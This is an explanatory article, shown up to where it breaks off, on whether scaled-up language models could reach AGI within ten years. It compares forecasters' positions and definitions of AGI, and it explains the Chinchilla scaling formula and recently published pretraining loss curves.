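# AGI timelines: whether scaled-up language models could reach AGI within ten years, and how the positions differ

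## What a claim about AGI timelines contains

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, and published timelines differ widely. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) compares two extremes. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thought AI might be two or three years from surpassing almost all people at almost everything, while the economist William Nordhaus allowed that it could take more than a hundred years.

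In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute part of this gap to differences in how people define AGI and what they are forecasting. They also find that much disagreement remains when definitions and targets are the same. People with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. It therefore helps to separate disagreements over definitions and targets from the rest before weighing any evidence.

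### How an LLM-style system works

Most of the argument concerns systems built around a large language model (LLM). The model is a transformer, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in a 2017 paper. Software first cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a list of numbers. These lists pass through many layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes some information from earlier tokens into each token's list, and a second operation then transforms each list separately. At the end, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its calculations depend on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers that control how strongly each signal counts at each step.

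In pretraining, a network learns its weights by predicting the next token. The developer runs it over trillions of tokens, largely from the internet, and compares each prediction with the token that actually came next. If the network gave that token a probability of *p*, its error is −ln *p*, which is zero if *p* was 100%, about 0.7 if it was 50%, and about 4.6 if it was 1%. An algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The network learns whatever helps it predict, including grammar and chemistry, without anyone programming these in. Current models learn from images, sound and video as well as text.

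Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This works best when success is indisputable, as when a proof is verified or code passes its tests. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI, gives this as one reason models have improved so much in mathematics and programming.

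Developers deploy the model with tools. The model writes a command, such as a search or an instruction to run a file. Ordinary software executes the command and adds the result to the text the model is working from. A system that repeats this loop for hours is what the industry calls an agent.

The model's weights stay fixed while an agent works. In *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*, Sharma reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described models as "frozen" before deployment. An agent can find something out on Monday and use it on Tuesday only if the surrounding software saves a note and adds it to the model's context. Only more training can make a lasting change to the model itself. Several arguments about what LLM-style systems can't do start from this fact.

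### Five things missing from "AGI by 2030"

Take the short claim "AGI by 2030". A listener can't agree or disagree with it yet, because at least five things are missing.

A claim about AGI timelines starts with a definition of AGI. OpenAI defines it as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Hassabis defines it as a system with every human cognitive capability, including the ability to invent a new theory of physics, as well as physical skill. A system could meet the first definition years before the second.

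A claim about AGI timelines also includes a route. AGI by 2030 might come from larger and better-trained language models, from AI systems that take over AI research and find the remaining steps themselves, or from a design that nobody has built yet. Forecasters who agree on the date but expect different routes should change their minds in response to different evidence. A stall in the returns to bigger training runs would be strong evidence against the first route but would hardly affect the case for the third.

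The claim also lacks a probability. "By 2030" can mean a 50% chance by that year, a 10% chance that deserves attention, or the single most likely year. In an invented example, a forecaster gives 2027 a 15% chance and the four years after it 12%, 10%, 8% and 6%. The most likely year is 2027, but the running total doesn't pass 50% until 2031, the median year. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems automate AI research, has a similar gap. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues wrote in a footnote that the story showed roughly their most likely case and that their median date was somewhat later, but many readers took the title as the forecast.

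Fourth, forecasters don't always state the conditions their forecasts depend on, which are usually that investment continues and nobody calls a halt. Sarma and colleagues do state that their analysis largely assumes investment, scaling and improvement will persist, and they list what could break that assumption: a technical plateau, a shortage of compute, tighter credit, public backlash or regulation. The condition matters a lot for dates after 2030. BlueDot reasoned in 2025 that a $1 trillion computing cluster would be possible within five years and would probably be close to the most the US economy could sustain. If that's right and AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, the chance of it arriving in each following year should be lower, because the inputs can no longer grow as fast.

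The last part of a timeline claim is its evidence, which may be a survey of researchers, a forecasting platform, a model of computing power, an extrapolated trend, or the private impressions of someone who works at an AI company. Some people also treat large technology firms' spending as an implicit forecast. Sarma and colleagues point out that this is circular, because the firms that spend the most often also make the boldest claims about dates.

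Published claims sometimes supply most of this. RAND (2025), in an earlier paper written with the Centre for Future Generations, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work, gives a plausible window of 2030 to 2040 or potentially earlier, and cites trends in AI capabilities, expert surveys and policy analysis as evidence. The sentence that gives the window still includes neither a percentage nor a route. A complete version of the short claim would be clumsy but specific enough to argue with: "There is a 50% chance that by the end of 2030 LLM-style systems, improved mainly through more compute and RL, will do most remote work as well as a professional, provided that investment keeps growing and no government stops large training runs; the main evidence is the trend in the length of tasks they complete."

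### Three positions

Most timeline claims fall near one of three positions, which differ on both date and route.

People who hold the imminent position think AGI is likely within about three years, mostly by the present route, with AI speeding up AI research along the way. The best-known of them is Amodei, who uses the term "powerful AI". According to Sarma and colleagues, he told a Davos audience in January 2026 to expect models performing at the level of Nobel laureates across multiple fields in one to two years, and he describes the mechanism as a loop in which models that are good at coding and research help produce the next generation. The evidence consists of fast-rising test scores, the growing length of tasks that AI completes alone, and signs that AI already does part of the work inside AI companies. Those signs are the most relevant evidence and the hardest to check, because they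 come largely from researchers at the companies, who have incentives to stress them.

The scaling position holds that LLM-style systems can reach AGI in roughly five to ten years through more compute, more data and steadily improving methods, without any such loop. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, came close to this position when he said that his company knew how to build AGI and that superintelligence might be "thousands of days" away (two thousand days is about five and a half years), though he has often sounded as if he expects it sooner. The evidence for the position is mostly about inputs. BlueDot cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that by 2030 developers could train a model with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023. That is about the same jump as the one from GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent paragraph, to GPT-4. The weak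 point is the step from inputs to outcome, because compute can keep growing and models can keep getting better at prediction without producing general intelligence.

According to the new-architecture position, LLM-style systems won't reach AGI however far developers scale them, and a different design or way of learning has to come first. Its most prominent advocate is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta in late 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is a more thorough sceptic. The evidence is a list of missing abilities, plus arguments about why scale won't supply them. In Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, LeCun argues that training on text alone can't produce human-level intelligence, because all public internet text comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly the visual information that a child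 takes in during the first four years of life. As stated, this counts against text-only training, which the leading developers no longer do. LeCun's case against current systems depends much more on a separate argument, that generative methods fail on continuous, noisy data such as video.

LeCun's wording has also varied. In February 2026, the *Hindustan Times* reported that he had called language models a dead end. In June, Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reported that he had conceded that building better language models could be one path, but "kind of a slow way". Only the first statement is strictly the new-architecture position, since the second is about speed.

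### Date and route are separate questions

The date someone predicts for AGI doesn't determine whether they expect language models to lead to it, as the views of four people show. The positions therefore don't fit on one line, with believers in language models at the early end and doubters at the late end.

| | Within about three years | Later, or no firm date |
|---|---|---|
| **The present route is enough** | Dario Amodei: one to two years, as of January 2026 | Ege Erdil: around 2045, as of 2025 |
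| **Something new is needed** | Demis Hassabis: 2028 or 2029, as of 2026 | Yann LeCun: "years away", as of February 2026 |

Hassabis's predicted date for AGI has moved much earlier, while his list of what is missing has barely changed. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz that AGI was five to ten years off and that one or two big breakthroughs were probably still necessary, in areas such as continual learning (lasting improvement from experience after deployment), memory and long-term planning. In February he said five to eight years. By May he was suggesting around 2030, and later in the year 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. The same article reports that he named continual learning and memory as unsolved in an April interview. He seems to expect the breakthroughs soon, unless he no longer thinks they are necessary.

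Part of the shift could also come from a change in definition. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, attaches the newest date to human-level cognition "across a broad range of abilities", which sounds looser than requiring all of them, as the January definition did. But Hassabis also proposed an "Einstein Test" for AGI in the same interview, so the standard may not be much lower.

Hassabis and LeCun are in the same row of the table, but they agree on little. Hassabis is sure that large foundation models (the class that includes LLMs) will be a key component of AGI, and is unsure only whether they will be all of it. He explicitly told Kantrowitz that he rejects LeCun's view that they are a dead end. How different an architecture must be to count as "new" is a separate question.

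Erdil's placement is less secure than the other three because his route is inferred, though his dates are clear. In April 2025 he gave a median of about 20 years until the full automation of remote work. When Dwarkesh Patel asked him on a podcast about an AI that could simply replace a remote worker, he said around 2045. The route is inferred from his work on GATE, an Epoch AI model that ties automation to the growth of compute, which he discussed on the Future of Life Institute podcast. Someone who models the future this way expects the present inputs to keep mattering and thinks far more of them are needed.

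### RAND's typology, and the economic sceptics

Sarma and colleagues instead sort expert opinion into three archetypes. "Scaling maximalists" expect AGI in the late 2020s to early 2030s from current architectures and AI-assisted research. "Paradigm shift advocates" think deep learning is a sound foundation but scaling it isn't enough. Those with shorter timelines expect targeted innovations to close the gap by the mid-2030s to 2040s, while the more sceptical expect to need a radical departure, in the 2050s or later. "Economic skeptics" expect economic transformation in the 2040s or later.

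Language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) drafted most of the report's text. The human researchers directed the work, checked every citation, and corrected the invented references and overstated claims they found. The AI drafting is probably a minor problem for a sorting scheme, which readers can test against the people it sorts, but a better reason for caution about individual figures.

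This test shows two weaknesses in the scheme. "Scaling maximalist" merges the imminent and scaling positions, although the absence of AGI in 2029 would refute the imminent position but not the scaling one. The scheme also ties each route to a date, so it has no natural place for Hassabis, who thinks breakthroughs are still missing but gives a date of 2028. The authors do say that these are ideal types and that individuals may hold hybrid views.

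Their third archetype, the economic sceptic, is the most useful because it identifies people who are answering a different question. An economic sceptic may fully accept that AGI will exist by 2030 but doubt that it would change the economy quickly, because it takes time to build robots and factories, satisfy regulators, reorganise companies and overcome political resistance. Sarma and colleagues separate three moments: when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it enters widely used products, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. AI researchers usually forecast the first and economists the last, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right.

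People disagree about how long the gap would last. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads much faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), but signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganizing a firm around one. The main argument for a short gap is that a sufficiently capable AI, unlike an electric motor, could help with its own deployment by learning how a company works and clearing obstacles as it met them. Current adoption figures provide little evidence about this because they describe systems without that ability.

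## How the definition of AGI moves the date

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, puts a 50% chance on "minimal AGI" by 2028 and expects "full AGI" three to six years after that, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He gave both forecasts in one interview, Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), so the gap comes from the definition, not from different evidence. The effect can be much larger in surveys. Sarma and colleagues report that the median answer in one poll of AI researchers moved by 69 years when the question changed from human-level machine intelligence to the full automation of labour.

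Legg defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He had given much the same definition on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, adding that such a machine might also do more. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including rare achievements such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony.

Legg's proposed test has two parts. The system first has to pass a broad set of tests covering typical human cognitive tasks. Teams of people with full access to every detail of the system then spend months looking for an ordinary task that it keeps failing. This second part is harder than the word "minimal" suggests, because the system fails the test if they find even one.

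Legg's forecast leaves an even chance that minimal AGI won't arrive by 2028. If it does arrive in 2028, the gap he expects between minimal and full AGI would put full AGI at about 2031 to 2034. He doesn't claim that minimal AGI will be cheap, widely available or economically important when it first exists. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* quotes him as still "comfortable" with the 50% figure in September 2026, so he kept his estimate in a year when his colleague Hassabis shortened his own timeline by several years.

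### Stricter definitions

Legg also co-wrote a 2023 paper, *Levels of AGI*, which rates systems by how many tasks they can do and how well they do each one. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, explains that the paper compares AI with people who are skilled at the task, since employers hire specialists rather than randomly selected people. "Competent AGI" matches the 50th percentile of skilled people, "expert AGI" matches the 90th, and AI at the top level outperforms everyone. The systems must handle "a wide range" of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as planning and judging their own work. The paper doesn't specify exactly how wide that range must be, and as Todd points out, any cut-off on a continuous scale is arbitrary.

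OpenAI's charter defines AGI by jobs rather than abilities, using the standard of "most economically valuable work". Todd takes this to mean that employers would rather hire the AI for almost any job. Taken literally, the standard is lower, since "most" could mean just over half. The share would depend on whether work is measured by hours, wages or number of tasks, and Sarma and colleagues note that the charter doesn't specify which tasks qualify or what "most" means. If physical work counts, the date also depends on progress in robotics.

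Todd quotes Amodei's description of his Nobel-level "powerful AI" as "a country of geniuses in a datacentre", which implies a large number of such systems working at once. The natural test would be whether they solve important open problems in several sciences. A system could conceivably pass that test and still be bad at ordinary tasks, such as dealing with a contractor decorating a bathroom. It would then be powerful AI without being minimal AGI, so the order of the definitions from least to most demanding is only approximate.

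Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) closes that gap. Ryan Greenblatt introduced the idea in 2024, and Kokotajlo and colleagues, who wrote *AI 2027*, use it in their forecasting model. A TED-AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, including adapting to new situations and learning new skills. An evaluator could pick any profession that people can do remotely and compare the system with the best people in that profession. A weakness that shows up across many professions, such as forgetting last week's work, would rule a system out.

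Hassabis's definition of January 2026 is stricter still, requiring the physical skill of elite athletes as well as the creativity of Einstein, Picasso and Mozart. Gary Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, accepts this definition and concludes that AGI won't arrive this decade. Hassabis's own latest date of 2028 or 2029 is earlier than the one Legg's forecast implies for full AGI, even though Legg's target is slightly easier because it requires no physical skill. Hassabis may be more optimistic than Legg, but his standard also seems to have loosened. Both men direct the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that its launch essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, which doesn't include athletic ability.

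### Scoring AGI out of 100

Most of these definitions leave the evaluator to decide what to test. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this with a definition that can be scored. They define AGI as AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed over about a century by studying which test results tend to rise and fall together.

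The scoring covers ten broad abilities from the theory, each worth 10 points to reward breadth. Each broad ability consists of narrower ones with their own points. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for induction, two each for deduction and for understanding other people's beliefs, and one each for planning and for working out an unstated rule from feedback. Each narrow ability comes with sample tasks adapted from human tests. A person grades the AI on them, using the best tests available at the time, and adds up the points, with a total of 100% meaning AGI.

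| Ability (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a three-city trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
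| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two invented words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 lost more points on long-term memory storage than on any other ability, 10 of the 43 it missed. The tasks require a system to retain something new and use it later, such as the ending of a novel draft it read yesterday or a balance sheet format agreed during the week. Both models, whose weights stay fixed in use, scored zero on every part. GPT-5 lost another seven points on speed and six each on working memory, retrieval and vision. A perfect score on long-term memory storage would therefore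 have raised its total only to 67%.

That figure probably understates how much the missing memory matters. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90% but no long-term storage would still have a form of amnesia, and they compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part. If the overall score were the lowest of the ten scores instead of their sum, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero, with no measured progress between 2023 and 2025. Under the sum, the score rose 30 points in roughly two and a half years, and a straight line through the two totals reaches 100% in early 2029. Two data points are far too few for a reliable forecast, but the example shows that the rule for combining scores can determine whether AGI looks three years away or no closer than before.

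*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, criticises the framework for letting the evaluator decide how to set the weights, adapt human tests to machines, treat memory and add up the scores. The list of abilities itself is hard to bend towards a preferred verdict, because psychologists outside the AI debate fixed it. The paper also finds the definition unclear on whether answering prompts well is enough. OpenAI's charter explicitly requires autonomy, whereas a system might in principle score 100% on this framework without being able to run a project unattended.

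In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Earlier that year, Todd guessed that GPT-5.4, running as an agent, would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but he doubted that it would reach full marks in every domain. Grading a 2026 agent would require deciding whether saved notes count as long-term memory, which could change the score by up to 10 points. An agent can save a shopping list to a file and read it back the next day, which looks like a pass if only the behaviour matters. But Hendrycks and colleagues describe similar workarounds, such as very long contexts and search tools, as "capability contortions" that hide a missing ability. They suggest that real long-term memory might involve a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

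### GPT-6 Astra under each definition

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a useful test case because people have already called it AGI. The research firm Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that Astra, without being told to, wrote its own software libraries during play to help it solve ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. But what it learned disappeared at the end of the run, and its best result needed memory-management software from OpenAI. Forrester also finds that current models don't negotiate trade-offs, adapt to a user's preferences over months or build up the shared context that a colleague would.

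Other reported gaps are less specific to Astra. In April, Hassabis said the problems with current systems included basic errors of logic and inconsistent performance, according to Tom's Guide. Todd's list of gaps from early 2026 includes projects lasting more than a couple of days, visual navigation, and dealing with people who try to cheat the system. He was writing about older models, so Astra may have closed some of these gaps. The verdicts in the table are inferences from this evidence, not official grades.

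| Definition | Does Astra meet it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | Probably not | Most people keep what they learn from one day to the next; Legg himself says it is too early to declare AGI |
| *Levels of AGI*, "competent" | Arguable | Earlier models were already at expert level on many coding and mathematics tasks, but learning over weeks is a metacognitive skill too |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | The maximum is 90% without long-term storage, unless the grader counts notes |
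| OpenAI's charter | No | Many jobs depend on shared context and on work with little supervision |
| Powerful AI | Not shown | The evidence is strongest in mathematics and software, and the definition covers multiple fields |
| TED-AI | No | Weak long-term learning would count against it in nearly every profession |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | No | It also needs a new theory of physics and a capable body |

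Astra falls short of most of these definitions, by very different margins. If researchers solved continual learning next year and changed nothing else, Astra's successor might come close to minimal AGI and would gain up to 10 points under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. It would be much better at paid work, but to meet OpenAI's standard it would still have to outperform people across most of the economy. This would do little to produce a robot with an athlete's coordination. A forecaster who expects continual learning soon can therefore consistently give a date before 2030 for minimal AGI and a much later one for a definition that requires such a robot.

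The DeepMind Institute's launch essay concedes that current systems still fail at some basic tasks, but says "we expect those gaps to be closed soon". That forecast would have to come true before the easier definitions of AGI were met.

### The claim that AGI is already here

In early 2026, Todd noted, a growing number of people on X were calling Claude Code (Anthropic's programming agent) and GPT-5.3 AGI. The term's history gives them some support. Todd credits the researcher Ben Goertzel with introducing "AGI" around 2007 to contrast with narrow AI, such as a program that only plays chess, although Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 1997 definition by Mark Gubrud. Compared with a chess program, a model that can translate, write software and answer legal questions is general. Defenders of the claim often add that the models are already intelligent enough and that developers only need to build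 the right software around them.

Todd replies, first, that some of the gaps seem to him to be missing skills that no surrounding software would supply. Second, even if software would be enough, building it is a large part of the problem, so AGI doesn't exist until someone has built it. The second reply seems right for anyone who defines AGI by what a system can do. It is weaker against someone who only means that current models are general in the older sense.

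The argument resumed after Astra's release. On 6 September Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". Marcus answered within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Huang sells the hardware these systems run on, and Forrester thought the post sounded more like marketing than measurement. Legg then told the *Financial Times* that such declarations were premature.

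Forrester nevertheless agrees with Huang's conclusion, and unlike him it can point to criteria it published in August 2025. It defined AGI as software that autonomously pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. It also predicted four stages, and it now places Astra in the first, "competent AGI". Publishing criteria in advance is much better than inventing them afterward. But the first stage covers systems that work "within a specific domain" and under close supervision, which conflicts with "autonomously" and "across domains" in the firm's general definition. Forrester's "competent AGI" is also a lower bar than the level of the same name in *Levels of AGI*.

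Forrester accuses the sceptics of shifting their definition of AGI towards superintelligence. It cites Marcus, who helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues but now argues from ten requirements in a bet, several of which Forrester considers superhuman. This is a fair complaint about Marcus's consistency, but it doesn't support the claim about Astra, because AGI has not yet been reached under the definition he helped write either. Requiring the abilities of the best human experts also falls well short of superintelligence as some researchers use the word. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, describe it as a system more capable than large organisations of humans.

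The positions differ surprisingly little on the facts. Forrester says that Astra's learning ends with the session, and Hassabis calls continual learning an unsolved problem, yet only Forrester concludes that AGI is here. Todd worries that if people come to believe AGI has arrived and the world looks much the same, they may dismiss warnings about systems that really could do almost everything a person can. He would rather people name the specific ability they mean, such as automating AI research or doing most remote work at or below the cost of a skilled human.

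### Existence, deployment and economic change

Even when people agree on a definition of AGI, they can date it by when the capability first exists, when it is widely used, or when it affects the economy. Sarma and colleagues point out that the first date may be hard to determine, because laboratory tests measure narrow performance better than broad competence in real work. Legg's forecast and the Hendrycks score both concern this first date. The definition in OpenAI's charter does too if showing that AI could outperform people is enough, but requiring companies to have begun replacing workers would give a later date.

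Cost is one reason AGI might not be widely used as soon as it exists. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold each year, even if investment in computing slows. If, hypothetically, the first AGI appeared in 2028 and needed $10 million of compute to do one professional's work for a year, it would be a scientific milestone, but almost no employer could afford to use it. At that rate of decline, the same work would cost about $39,000 in 2032, and AGI would start to compete with ordinary salaries. Genewein and colleagues caution that more advanced systems may need much more compute, which would delay this.

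The economy could also change before AGI exists. The same price falls would make the abilities of 2026 models very cheap even if the best models stopped improving, and Genewein and colleagues expect that to automate a good deal of cognitive work. Some forecasters therefore predict "transformative AI" instead, which Holden Karnofsky defined in 2016 by its effects, as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system that was excellent at scientific research and poor at most other jobs might qualify. Hendrycks and colleagues reject economic measures of AGI because a narrow product like the iPhone can also earn billions. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once used such a measure, treating AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit.

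Which date matters depends on the decision. Sarma and colleagues argue that safety and security measures should follow the first appearance of a capability, since a dangerous capability can matter before anyone sells it, while policies on jobs and education can follow measured changes in the economy. They also describe 2024 exercises in which participants role-played a government's response to AGI. The participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

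## How more compute is turned into ability

Developers can spend extra compute on a language model during pretraining, during reinforcement learning, or while the model answers a question. The scaling position depends on these uses of compute continuing to improve models, and on the improvements together producing general ability. Pretraining has the longest record of measurements.

### The pretraining formula

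A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, training data and training compute. The error falls along a power law as these inputs grow (Weng 2026, *Scaling Laws, Carefully*), so each tenfold increase in an input cuts the error by a similar proportion. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, working with OpenAI, reported this pattern for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, with some trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude.

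They recommended putting most of any increase in compute into a bigger model and only a little into more data, which turned out to be wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the mistake to extrapolating from the early part of many training runs, which favoured large models trained briefly. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and revised the advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Their large model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters (weights) and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 and other flagship models of the time were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter.

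Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the model's average error per token, the −ln *p* of pretraining. Researchers call it the loss.
- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data. Text is partly unpredictable, since a writer may choose "sofa" or "couch" for no reason that a reader could know.
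- A/N^α is the extra error from having a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra error from having finite data. Researchers fit A, B, α and β to the results of real training runs.

Training takes about 6 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOP), so with a fixed compute budget C, a larger model gets fewer tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best split by replacing D with C/(6N) and finding the N that minimizes the loss. At that N, αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. If α and β are the same, the two kinds of extra error are equal, and both the model and the data should grow with the square root of compute.

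*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives all the constants for C4, a collection of web text: E is about 1.87, A about 521, B about 1,488, and both exponents about 0.353. The table applies them to a model of Chinchilla's size and to one with ten times the compute.

| | Chinchilla's size | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 70 billion | 221 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
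| Training compute | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Error from finite size | 0.078 | 0.052 |
| Error from finite data | 0.077 | 0.052 |
| Error that always remains (E) | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| Total loss (L) | 2.02 | 1.97 |

Ten times the compute cuts the reducible error (everything except E) by a third, but the total error hardly changes. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct token (the geometric mean) rises from 13.2% to 13.9%. Whether that improvement is small or large depends on what it enables the model to do.

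The exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues published, 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data, imply that a tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible error by slightly less, 30%. In 2024 a team at Epoch AI that included Ege Erdil reconstructed the underlying data from a chart in the paper and found that the published constants fitted it poorly. Their corrected exponents, about 0.35 and 0.37, imply a cut of 34%. The difference grows with larger increases in compute. Halving the reducible error takes about 90 times the compute with the published exponents and about 50 times with the corrected ones. The 10,000-fold increase over GPT-4 that Epoch AI thinks possible by 2030 would remove 76% of the reducible error with the published exponents and 81% with the corrected ones, if the formula held that far.

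The scaling formula may not hold far beyond the runs it was fitted to. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to Hoffmann and colleagues' smaller runs and used it to predict their larger ones, across a 50-fold gap in compute. The formula described the full set of runs well, but its predictions got worse as the gap widened. Its constants also depend on the training text. For the same compute budget, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a best size of 40 billion parameters on one dataset, while another of their methods gives 73 billion on C4. The formula is therefore much more reliable for a developer planning its next model after small trial runs on its own data than for a forecaster describing a model of 2032.

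Companies also deliberately depart from the split between model size and training tokens that minimises loss for a given training budget, because a smaller model trained on far more tokens costs less each time someone uses it.

### OpenAI's loss curve

By early 2025 many people thought that pretraining was nearing its limits. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, wrote that growing evidence suggested pretraining "may be hitting a wall" and that companies were turning to other methods. The leading companies kept their models' losses secret, so outsiders couldn't check this until November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

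The figures are log-perplexities. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that log-perplexity is another name for the average error per token, which is L in the formula. OpenAI measures it on part of its own codebase that it keeps out of training. Code is more predictable than web text, so these figures are much lower than those in the table and can't be compared with them.

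GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 per token and GPT-4 about 0.91, which means the typical probability they gave the correct token rose from 37% to 40%. A model with a loss of about 0.76, or a typical probability of 47%, began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics.

Most of that fall came in one year. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), published by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress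 between 2023 and late 2025 came from reinforcement learning and reasoning, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception.

People who saw a slowdown in 2025 were largely right about OpenAI at the time, but wrong if they took it for a permanent limit. Commenting on METR's analysis in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) gives a mundane explanation for both the slowdown and the later acceleration. By this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and had a lot of unused computing capacity to help it catch up. Pachocki's account is compatible with this. He attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though he says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

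The explanation affects forecasts. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would reach the middle of that range in about five months at the 2026 rate, or in just over three years at the earlier rate. If gw is right, neither rate is reliable for forecasting, because the earlier one includes a delay and the 2026 one includes the catching up. At the average rate since GPT-4's release, roughly 0.04 a year, OpenAI would get there in about a year and a half.

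Some also doubt the curve itself. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for this. Longer tokens are each harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could make the flat stretch look flatter than it is. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible because the held-out dataset is small. In reply, Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. It gives some outside support because it also falls over time.

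OpenAI's curve plots loss against date, so nobody outside these companies can use it to test the scaling law. Raschka would like to see the same models plotted against training compute. Without that, a reader can't tell how much of the fall in loss came from bigger runs and how much from better methods. The curve is good evidence that pretraining still works, but much weaker evidence that it lowers loss at the rate the scaling law predicts.

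### From lower error to new abilities

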